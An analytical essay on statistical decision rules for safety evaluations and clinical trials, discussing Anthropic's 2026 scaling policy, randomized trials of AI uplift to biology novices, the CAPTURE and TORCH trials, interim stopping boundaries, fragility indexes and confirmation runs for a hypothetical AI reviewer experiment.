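Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July calls for strong arguments for safety instead of fixed levels. The company promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3's for the kind of risk that concerned it with Opus 4, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether each report's case is good enough.

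The main question is now whether a model can replace the rare experts who could develop new weapons, which is harder to answer than the earlier question of whether it can help a novice. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this higher threshold, but called it "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It judged the same of Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and kept its existing biological safeguards. Those safeguards apply to Fable, the version open to everyone. Approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which is the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

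Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic applied the next level of safeguards to a model it could not place well below a threshold. At the higher threshold in 2026, the company made a judgement under uncertainty and left its safeguards as they were. The practical difference may be small, because Anthropic plans to meet that threshold by extending ASL-3 protection to a wider range of uses. The older rule was still a better gate, because an outsider could tell beforehand what an unclear result would lead to, whereas an argument can be made to fit almost any result. MCNAIR, which reviewed the September decision from outside, urged Anthropic to expand its trials with people and bring in independent assessors.

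Anthropic handled another threshold in a way that other teams could copy. Its earlier policy required a written analysis of sabotage risks once a model could do a certain amount of AI research. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that it still judged its newest model to be below that threshold, but that ruling out the capability had become harder and more subjective than it liked. It had therefore committed to writing the analysis for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whatever the verdict on the threshold. When the extra work is small compared with the harm a wrong verdict could do, a team can make the work compulsory and no longer has to settle whether each model has reached the threshold.

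### Larger trials of AI assistance to novices

Two trials published in February 2026 had more participants than Anthropic's. Both tested the AI models of mid-2025.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants had eight weeks in a real laboratory, without human guidance. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people did with AI and 5 of 76 did without it. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

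The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An analysis added afterwards pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A modest benefit seems likely, but the evidence for it comes from analyses weaker than the planned one.

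In the other trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, which is closer to 3.5 times. If we treat the 5% as exact, the interval for this simpler ratio is about 2.4 to 5.3.

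| Trial | Outcome | Ratio (95% interval) | Against a limit of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Score for a written plan | 2.5 (about 1.8 to 3.6) | Indeterminate |
| Hong and colleagues | All three core laboratory tasks completed | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Below |
| Zhang and colleagues | Problems solved at a computer | About 3.5 (2.4 to 5.3) | Indeterminate |

The laboratory trial found no significant difference, yet it is the only one of the three with a conclusive result at the limit of 2.8. With a limit of 2, it would have been indeterminate too. The comparison is only illustrative, because Anthropic chose 2.8 for written plans, which it considers a much weaker stand-in for real work. A lower limit might be right when the outcome measured is success in a laboratory.

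The trials differ mainly in what they measured. Text can more easily help people answer questions than work with their hands, and participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the transcripts and found that the AI models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave better advice in their tests. The laboratory result may therefore have been too out of date to be reassuring by the time it appeared. Zhang and colleagues also found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so people may get more out of the same models as they learn to use them.

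Researchers disagree about how strict such trials should be. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and recommend at least 95% power with an alpha of 5%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets an alpha of 0.5% for new causal claims. A one-sided test with 95% power to detect a doubling of the laboratory trial's 6.6% success rate would need about 440 people per group at an alpha of 5% and 720 at 0.5%. The stricter alpha suits a scientific claim that others will build on. At a gate where the main concern is missing a danger, the extra people would be better used to detect smaller effects.

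### Does precaution make the measurement pointless?

Anthropic had already decided to put stricter protections on its next top model before it tested Opus 4. One could object that the testing was for show, since no plausible result would have changed how the company released the model. More generally, if a clear failure and an unclear result both lead to safeguards, a company might save the cost of testing and apply safeguards to every model.

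For Opus 4 on its release day, the objection is largely correct. But Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 in the same trial, and that model's lower uplift was part of the reason for releasing it under ASL-2. The company also had to check that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4, and it left open the option of removing the new safeguards if later work showed they were unnecessary.

Safeguards also burden legitimate users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards stepped in during less than 5% of sessions on average and caught some harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because too many were false alarms. Better evidence about which kinds of help matter can make safeguards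 narrower as well as stronger, so that biologists have fewer ordinary questions refused.

Timing is another reason to have both. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published lessons from the laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out during the trial. A company can't wait for such a trial before each release, so METR recommends developing safeguards first and running large trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the safeguards are still right. METR limits this advice to reversible releases and to risks that are tolerable for a few months.

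The objection does hold for a trial so small that it rarely produces a clear result. With nine people per group and the spread of scores assumed earlier, a model with a true uplift of 2, well below the mark of 2.8, would pass only about 40% of the time. A company that runs only trials like this will apply safeguards to nearly every model and learn little about any of them. It may also accept this, because "we could not rule it out" sounds responsible and doesn't oblige anyone to investigate further.

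When the team writes the three-way rule, it should therefore also state when the default ends, what further data would replace it with a pass or a fail, and who pays for collecting them. One sentence is enough for Stage A: after a single miss, the team runs 164 more tasks within a week, and after a second miss, it returns the AI reviewer to its developers.

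## The CAPTURE and TORCH trials: results just across or just short of the line

Even when a rule allows three outcomes, a result can fall almost exactly on the line between two of them. Two drug trials had results this close to a line. CAPTURE, which tested the drug abciximab in heart patients, stopped early after its result barely crossed a stopping boundary. TORCH, which tested an inhaler in people with lung disease, narrowly missed the threshold for showing that the inhaler prolongs life. In either trial, a different outcome for one patient could have put the result on the other side of the line.

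### How CAPTURE crossed its boundary

*Randomised placebo-controlled trial of abciximab before and during coronary intervention* (CAPTURE investigators, 1997) compared abciximab, a drug that stops blood platelets from clumping together, with a placebo. The patients had chest pain at rest that continued despite treatment, and they were about to have angioplasty, in which doctors widen a narrowed heart artery with a small balloon. Angioplasty can itself cause a heart attack. They started abciximab or the placebo the day before the procedure, and the investigators counted how many died, had a heart attack or needed an urgent further procedure within 30 days.

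The CAPTURE investigators planned to enrol 1,400 patients and look at the data after 350 and 700. After the second look, the monitoring committee recommended a third look after 1,050. For the trial to stop early, the p-value had to be below 0.0001 at the first look, 0.001 at the second and 0.0072 at the third.

At the third look, 87 of 532 patients on placebo (16.4%) had had one of these events, compared with 56 of 518 on abciximab (10.8%). The p-value was 0.0064, and the committee recommended that the trial stop enrolling patients.

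The experts who judged the outcomes had not finished reviewing 74 of the 1,050 patients. One more event on abciximab would have raised the p-value to about 0.0086, and the trial would have continued. The decision to stop also depended on the choice of test. CAPTURE used a logrank test, as its plan required. The formula for Z in Stage B gives a p-value of about 0.009 for the same counts, which would have missed the boundary.

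The investigators had chosen an unusually strict boundary. An O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function would have allowed a p-value of up to about 0.018 at three quarters of the planned information, so neither the extra event nor the other formula would have mattered.

When recruitment stopped early, 1,266 patients had enrolled, only 134 fewer than planned. In the final analysis of 1,265 patients, the event rates were 15.9% on placebo and 11.3% on abciximab (p = 0.012). The estimated reduction in risk had shrunk from 34% to 29%.

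### How TORCH missed

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a lung disease, common in smokers, that makes breathing steadily harder. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold Advair, an inhaler that treats it with a combination of two drugs. Calverley, Anderson and colleagues (2007), in *Salmeterol and Fluticasone Propionate and Survival in Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, compared the combination with each drug alone and with a placebo in 6,112 patients. After three years, 12.6% of patients on the combination had died, compared with 15.2% on placebo.

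An independent committee had reviewed the deaths twice, after 358 and after 680 of the eventual 875. The planned analysis therefore adjusted the final p-value upward to keep the overall type I error at 5%. The table gives this result and three others that Calverley and colleagues reported. A hazard ratio below 1 means that patients on the combination died at a lower rate.

| Analysis | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
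|---|---|---|
| Planned main test, adjusted for the interim looks | 0.825 (0.681 to 1.002) | 0.052 |
| The same test without the adjustment | 0.820 (0.677 to 0.993) | 0.04 |
| Logrank test that also allowed for country | 0.815 (0.673 to 0.987) | 0.04 |
| Cox regression, which allowed for other patient characteristics | 0.811 (0.670 to 0.982) | 0.03 |

Only the first row counts as the trial's result, because the plan named it as the main test. The last two rows look better partly because nobody adjusted them for the interim looks. Even after a similar adjustment, the p-value from the Cox regression would probably have stayed below 0.05. If Calverley and colleagues had made that regression their main analysis, they would probably have reported a success.

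The type of stopping boundary may also have mattered. Calverley and colleagues point out that having the second look so close to the end made the final threshold harder to meet. An O'Brien-Fleming type of spending function with the same two looks would have required an unadjusted p-value below about 0.0435. The published confidence interval implies that it was about 0.042, so TORCH might just have passed. It would also have passed if 192 patients on the combination had died instead of 193, since the adjusted p-value would then have been about 0.046.

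The TORCH investigators knew whether 6,111 of the 6,112 patients were alive at three years, which left almost no room for dispute about who had died. In IMPACT, a later COPD trial, missing outcomes for 5.5% of patients led to a dispute over its finding on mortality, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

### How the regulator read TORCH

GSK asked the FDA to approve the inhaler for "increased survival and reduced exacerbations" (flare-ups of the disease), in the words of the Federal Register (2007) notice of the advisory meeting. On 1 May 2007, the committee voted 9 to 2 that the trial did not provide convincing evidence of longer survival, according to Pink Sheet's *Advair Survival Claim In Question; Data Not Robust, But Can’t Confirm*. Members also thought that a confirmatory trial might be impossible. They voted unanimously in favour on exacerbations, where the trial's p-value was below 0.001.

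In August the FDA turned the application down. According to GSK's account in FDAnews' *FDA Issues Not-Approvable Letter for Advair 500/50 in COPD*, the agency wanted to know how this dose compared with a lower one it had already approved, particularly for exacerbations. It would therefore be wrong to blame the rejection on the p-value of 0.052. That result did keep GSK from claiming a survival benefit, and the US label published by GSK still describes survival as "not significantly improved".

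The FDA does not always treat a missed threshold as final. Citeline's *Breo Ellipta Review Pits Clinical Benefits Against Statistical Shortcomings* reported that most of the agency's advisers favoured approving Breo, another GSK inhaler for COPD, although its trials had not succeeded on all their main outcomes. The survival claim from TORCH was harder to support because it rested on one trial.

The advisers had good reason to be cautious. If the true hazard ratio were 0.825, a new trial would need about 1,140 deaths in its two groups for 90% power, and TORCH had 424 in the two groups it compared. GSK later tested Breo against placebo in 16,485 patients with milder disease. The risk of death was about 12% lower with Breo, but the difference was again not significant, according to PMLive. Inhalers of this kind may well prevent some deaths, but probably fewer than TORCH suggested.

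Calverley and colleagues thought it more likely that the combination worked and that their trial was too small to show it. They had planned for a difference of 4.3 percentage points and found 2.6. Also, 44% of placebo patients stopped their study treatment, compared with 34% on the combination. Patients who stopped could then take active drugs, which would have made the groups more alike. This explanation is reasonable, but it fits almost any trial that narrowly misses, so it cannot replace the missing evidence.

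### One fault at the second look of Stage B

Suppose that at the second look of Stage B, people helped by the AI reviewer have caught 326 of 420 faults and people without help have caught 294 of 420. The gain is 7.6 percentage points, and Z is 2.511, which is above the original O'Brien-Fleming boundary of 2.454. A team using that boundary would stop and declare success. If the helped group had caught 325 faults instead, Z would be 2.429 and the experiment would continue.

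The Stage B team chose the spending-function version, whose boundary at this look is also 2.511. To four decimals, Z is 2.5112 and the boundary is 2.5114, so the experiment continues. A team that rounded both numbers to three decimals and treated a tie as a crossing would stop the experiment.

Z itself depends on a choice that many protocols leave out. The Stage B formula calculates the standard error from the share of faults caught in both arms together. Another common formula uses each arm's own share:

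$$Z = \frac{\hat p_{\text{aided}}-\hat p_{\text{unaided}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p_{\text{aided}}(1-\hat p_{\text{aided}})+\hat p_{\text{unaided}}(1-\hat p_{\text{unaided}})}{n}}}$$

This gives 2.521. Some software also applies a continuity correction, which slightly reduces the difference to account for counts being whole numbers. With the original formula, the correction lowers Z to 2.433.

| Formula for Z | Z | O'Brien-Fleming boundary, 2.454 | Spending-function boundary, 2.5114 |
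|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms together | 2.5112 | Stop | Continue |
| Each arm separately | 2.521 | Stop | Stop |
| Both arms together, with continuity correction | 2.433 | Continue | Continue |

All six combinations are defensible, and a protocol that specified only "an O'Brien-Fleming boundary at 2.5%" would permit any of them. An honest analyst might pick one without noticing there was a choice, while someone who wanted the experiment to stop could try all six and report one that justified stopping.

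### Whether the rule was met and how strong the evidence is

A team should answer these two questions separately. The yes-or-no answer to the first has to decide the gate, because a team that bends its rule for near misses no longer controls its type I error. The second is a matter of degree. Catching 325 faults instead of 326 changes the 95% confidence interval for the gain from about 1.7–13.5 points to about 1.4–13.3, which is too small a difference to change anyone's opinion of the AI reviewer.

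One way to express the strength of the evidence is the chance that a repeat would succeed. Suppose the first experiment has a Z statistic of $z$, and the repeat is $r$ times as large and has a threshold of 1.96. If nothing else is known about the size of the effect, the chance is

$$P(\text{repeat succeeds}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z\sqrt{r}-1.96}{\sqrt{1+r}}\right)$$

The square root in the denominator allows for chance variation in both experiments. For a new Stage B with 630 tasks per arm, $r$ is 1.5, and the chance of success is 76% after 326 catches and 74% after 325. The chance is about 65% for a repeat of CAPTURE at the same size and about 50% for TORCH, as it is for any result that lands on the threshold. A trial that narrowly passes therefore gives much less assurance than the word "significant" suggests. These figures are probably too high for a field in which most new methods don't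 help, because the formula doesn't account for that.

A near miss at an interim look does little harm because the experiment continues. With 325 catches at the second look, Stage B still has about a 95% chance of success at the end if the trend continues, and about 49% if the AI reviewer has no further effect. No more data will come after the last look, so a near miss there needs a separate plan.

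### Results that arrive after the stop

An experiment rarely ends at the moment its result crosses a boundary. In CAPTURE, 215 of the final 1,265 patients were not part of the third look. Subtracting the earlier counts from the final ones gives 14 events among the 103 later patients on placebo (13.6%) and 15 among the 112 on abciximab (13.4%). There is almost no difference between these rates, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 9 percentage points, which easily includes the 5.5-point benefit seen at the third look. Some of the added events may also have come from the 74 patients whose review was incomplete.

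Late data usually weaken the result of an experiment that stopped for success, because chance helped the earlier results reach the stopping boundary and later participants' results don't share that luck. The FDA text of ICH E20 calls for results with and without the late data, and for an investigation if the change is large enough to affect the balance of benefits and risks. The CAPTURE report gives both sets of figures, so readers can subtract one from the other.

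In Stage B, late data would come from tasks that people have reviewed but experts have not yet graded. Suppose the protocol specifies a separate standard error for each arm, so that the experiment stops at the second look, when people have caught 326 faults with help and 294 without. Experts then grade another 60 tasks per arm and find that people caught 44 of those faults with help and 45 without. The gain falls from 7.6 to 6.5 percentage points, and Z falls from 2.52 to 2.28.

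The protocol should specify in advance what happens then. A sensible rule is to pause the experiment when Z crosses the boundary, but open the gate to Stage C only if Z is still above 1.96 with the waiting tasks included. Here Z is still above 1.96, so the gate opens. Otherwise, the team would resume the experiment and test again at 630 tasks per arm. Continuing past a boundary can't raise the type I error.

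After a stop at exactly 2.52, the late tasks would pull Z below 1.96 about 13% of the time if the AI reviewer made no difference, but only about 2% of the time if it added 8 points. The rule therefore does little harm to good reviewers. It works only if the committee keeps the result confidential until the last grades are in.

Grades can also change after a look, when an expert corrects a mistake or two graders settle a disagreement. Late reports similarly changed the death counts in CAST. The team should save a dated copy of the data behind each look, so that outsiders can reproduce the decision from the data the committee had.

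### Why early successes look too large

Suppose the AI reviewer's true gain is 8 points and many teams run Stage B with the spending-function boundaries. The table shows where their experiments end and the average gain they observe.

| Experiment ends at | Share of experiments | Average observed gain |
|---|---|---|
| First look | 3% | 17.6 points |
| Second look | 52% | 10.0 points |
| Last look | 45% | 6.2 points |
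| All experiments | 100% | 8.6 points |

Experiments that stop early exaggerate the gain, and those that run to the end understate it because the ones with the luckiest early results have already stopped. Averaged over all experiments, the error is only about half a point. The exaggeration is worse when the true effect is small. If the AI reviewer adds only 4 points, about one experiment in nine stops at the second look, and those experiments show an average gain of more than 9 points.

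Bassler and colleagues measured this in medicine in 2010 by comparing 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same 63 questions that had not stopped early. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others (95% interval 0.65 to 0.77). For example, if the completed trials of a drug found a relative risk of 0.80, the stopped ones would have found about 0.57. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and CAPTURE had 143 at its third look. Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference to the size of the gap.

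Several statisticians, among them Goodman, Berry and Wittes, replied that the comparison was biased. In the Stage B table, for example, the teams that stopped early average 10.4 points and the rest 6.2, a ratio of about 1.7, although every team tested the same AI reviewer with the same design. The ratio therefore overstates how far the early stoppers' estimates are from the truth. For the same reason, leaving trials that stopped early out of a summary of the evidence would make a treatment look worse than it is.

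The statisticians were right about the ratio. However, some completed trials had no stopping rule and so did not have this bias, which means part of the gap that Bassler and colleagues found may be real exaggeration. Bassler and colleagues were also right to warn that readers of a single experiment that stopped early should expect the true effect to be smaller than the reported one, even though the average over all experiments is nearly correct.

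### Adjusted estimates

The FDA text of ICH E20 says the main estimate should have little or no bias and recommends planning an adjustment for the interim looks. If Stage B stops at the second look with an observed gain of 7.6 points, two common adjustments give different estimates.

One adjustment subtracts the average error over all experiments with the same design. If the true gain were about 7.1 points, such experiments would show an average gain of 7.6, so this method adjusts an observed gain of 7.6 to about 7.1.

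The other is a median unbiased estimate, which over many experiments is too high as often as it is too low. The statistician ranks all possible results, counting any stop at an earlier look as stronger than any stop at a later one. The estimate is the true gain for which half of all experiments would rank at least as high as this one. In Stage B it is still 7.6 points, because so few experiments stop at the first look that accounting for them barely changes the estimate.

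This second method makes no adjustment when a trial stops at its first look, because no earlier stop was possible. PANDA describes its use in MAPAC, a trial of mistletoe extract for pancreatic cancer that stopped at its first look, after 220 of 428 patients. Median survival was 4.8 months with the extract and 2.7 months without it, and the adjusted hazard ratio was 0.49. That estimate is "unbiased" for the design as a whole, but the method could not have removed any exaggeration caused by stopping so early.

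The Stage B team should report the observed gain beside the first adjusted estimate, and name the method in the protocol. The difference between 7.6 and 7.1 points is small compared with the confidence interval. The fact that the gain might be only 2 points matters more for a decision about Stage C.

### The fragility index

In 2014 Walsh and colleagues proposed the fragility index as a measure of how close a result is to the significance threshold. It is the smallest number of patients in the group with fewer events whose outcomes would have to change for a significant result to become non-significant. In 399 trials from leading medical journals, the median index was 8, and a quarter had an index of 3 or less. CAPTURE's final result has an index of about 5 at the ordinary 5% threshold.

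The index is popular largely because it is easy to understand. Carter, McKie and Storlie (2017) called it "a P-value in sheep's clothing". The criticism is largely fair, because the index depends on the p-value and the size of the trial and adds almost no other information. If Z is 2.51 and the threshold is 1.96, the index is about 7 with 420 tasks per arm and about 22 with 4,200, although the evidence against the null hypothesis is equally strong in both. The larger experiment isn't necessarily safer from grading mistakes, because ten times as many tasks will probably contain ten times as many mistakes.

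Good planning also tends to produce a low index, because a committee that enrols only as many patients as it needs and stops once the evidence is sufficient will often end up near its boundary. Judging trials by the index would favour those that exposed more people than necessary.

The number of changed outcomes that would reverse a decision becomes useful when a team compares it with the number of outcomes in doubt. At CAPTURE's third look, one changed outcome was enough to reverse the decision, and 74 patients were still under review. In APEX, which missed its first test at p = 0.054, the dispute was about one patient. In Stage B, if two graders disagree on 2% of the 840 tasks at the second look, about 17 grades are in dispute when a single catch decides whether the experiment stops. The team therefore has a reason to settle those grades before anyone calculates Z.

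### Specifying the whole analysis

The cheapest remedy is to leave nothing to choose. For Stage B, the protocol should fix:

- the formula for Z, including the standard error and any continuity correction
- the boundaries to four decimals, and whether a tie counts as crossing
- which tasks belong to a look, and what happens to those without a final grade
- how graders settle disagreements
- the code for the analysis, which the team has run on made-up data that includes a result on the boundary

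The team can also translate the boundary into counts. If each arm has 420 tasks and people without help catch 294 faults, people with help need to catch at least 327. A table listing the required number for every possible count in the unaided arm would prevent disputes about rounding. If the number of graded tasks differs from the plan, the team can use the same code to produce a new table before anyone opens the results.

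This stops people from choosing the formula that suits them, but a result of 327 still isn't much stronger than one of 326. To address that, the consequences on either side of the line need to be more similar.

### Buffer zones and confirmation runs

A buffer zone is a range of results around the threshold that leads to a separate action. Without that action, it only moves the threshold. If the Stage B team only raised the required Z from 1.96 to 2.2, people would argue about a result of 2.19 instead.

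The most useful action is a confirmation run, which is a new experiment with new tasks and its own alpha. Suppose for simplicity that the team analyses Stage B once, at the end, and that the confirmation run also has 630 tasks per arm. The team tests only the new data, with a threshold of 1.645, which corresponds to an alpha of 5%.

| Rule | False success if the AI reviewer makes no difference | Success if it adds 8 points | Second run needed if it adds 8 points |
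|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 1.96 or above | 2.5% | 90% | Never |
| Pass at 2.20 or above, confirm from 1.96 to 2.20 | 1.4% | 90% | 5% |
| Pass at 2.00 or above, confirm from 1.50 to 2.00 | 2.5% | 96% | 7% |
| Pass at 1.96 or above, repeat once at 1.96 after any failure | 4.9% | 99% | 10% |

The second rule asks narrow winners to prove themselves again. It nearly halves the rate of false successes with hardly any loss of power. The third gives narrow losers another chance and pays for it by raising the threshold for an immediate pass from 1.96 to 2.00:

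$$P(Z \ge 2.00) + P(1.50 \le Z < 2.00)\times 0.05 \approx 0.0228 + 0.0022 = 0.025$$

The last row describes a team that has no plan and repeats the experiment whenever a result disappoints it. If the team also leaves the first run out of its report, readers will believe the error rate is 2.5%.

A result can also fall on the edge of either buffer zone, at 1.50 or 2.20 for example, but the consequences are smaller. Under the third rule, a Z of 1.99 instead of 2.01 leads to a second run, which a reviewer that adds 8 points passes 94% of the time. Under a single threshold, a similar difference would decide between live use and rejection.

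Allowing a confirmation run also adds fewer tasks than it seems to, because the team seldom needs one. If the AI reviewer adds 8 points, the third rule requires about 42 extra tasks per arm on average. To reach the same 96% power with a single experiment, the team would have to plan about 170 more tasks per arm every time. A second run does delay the decision by weeks, though, and the team has to keep enough unused tasks for it.

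The third rule looks best for the gate to Stage C, since Stage C is small and has its own alarm for harm. The second rule would be better for the gate to general use of the AI reviewer, because a false success there would affect far more work. With three looks instead of one, the team could calculate its stopping boundaries for a total alpha of 2.2% and keep the rest of the alpha for the confirmation run. The first two looks would not need a buffer zone, because the team would already be collecting more data after any result short of the boundary.
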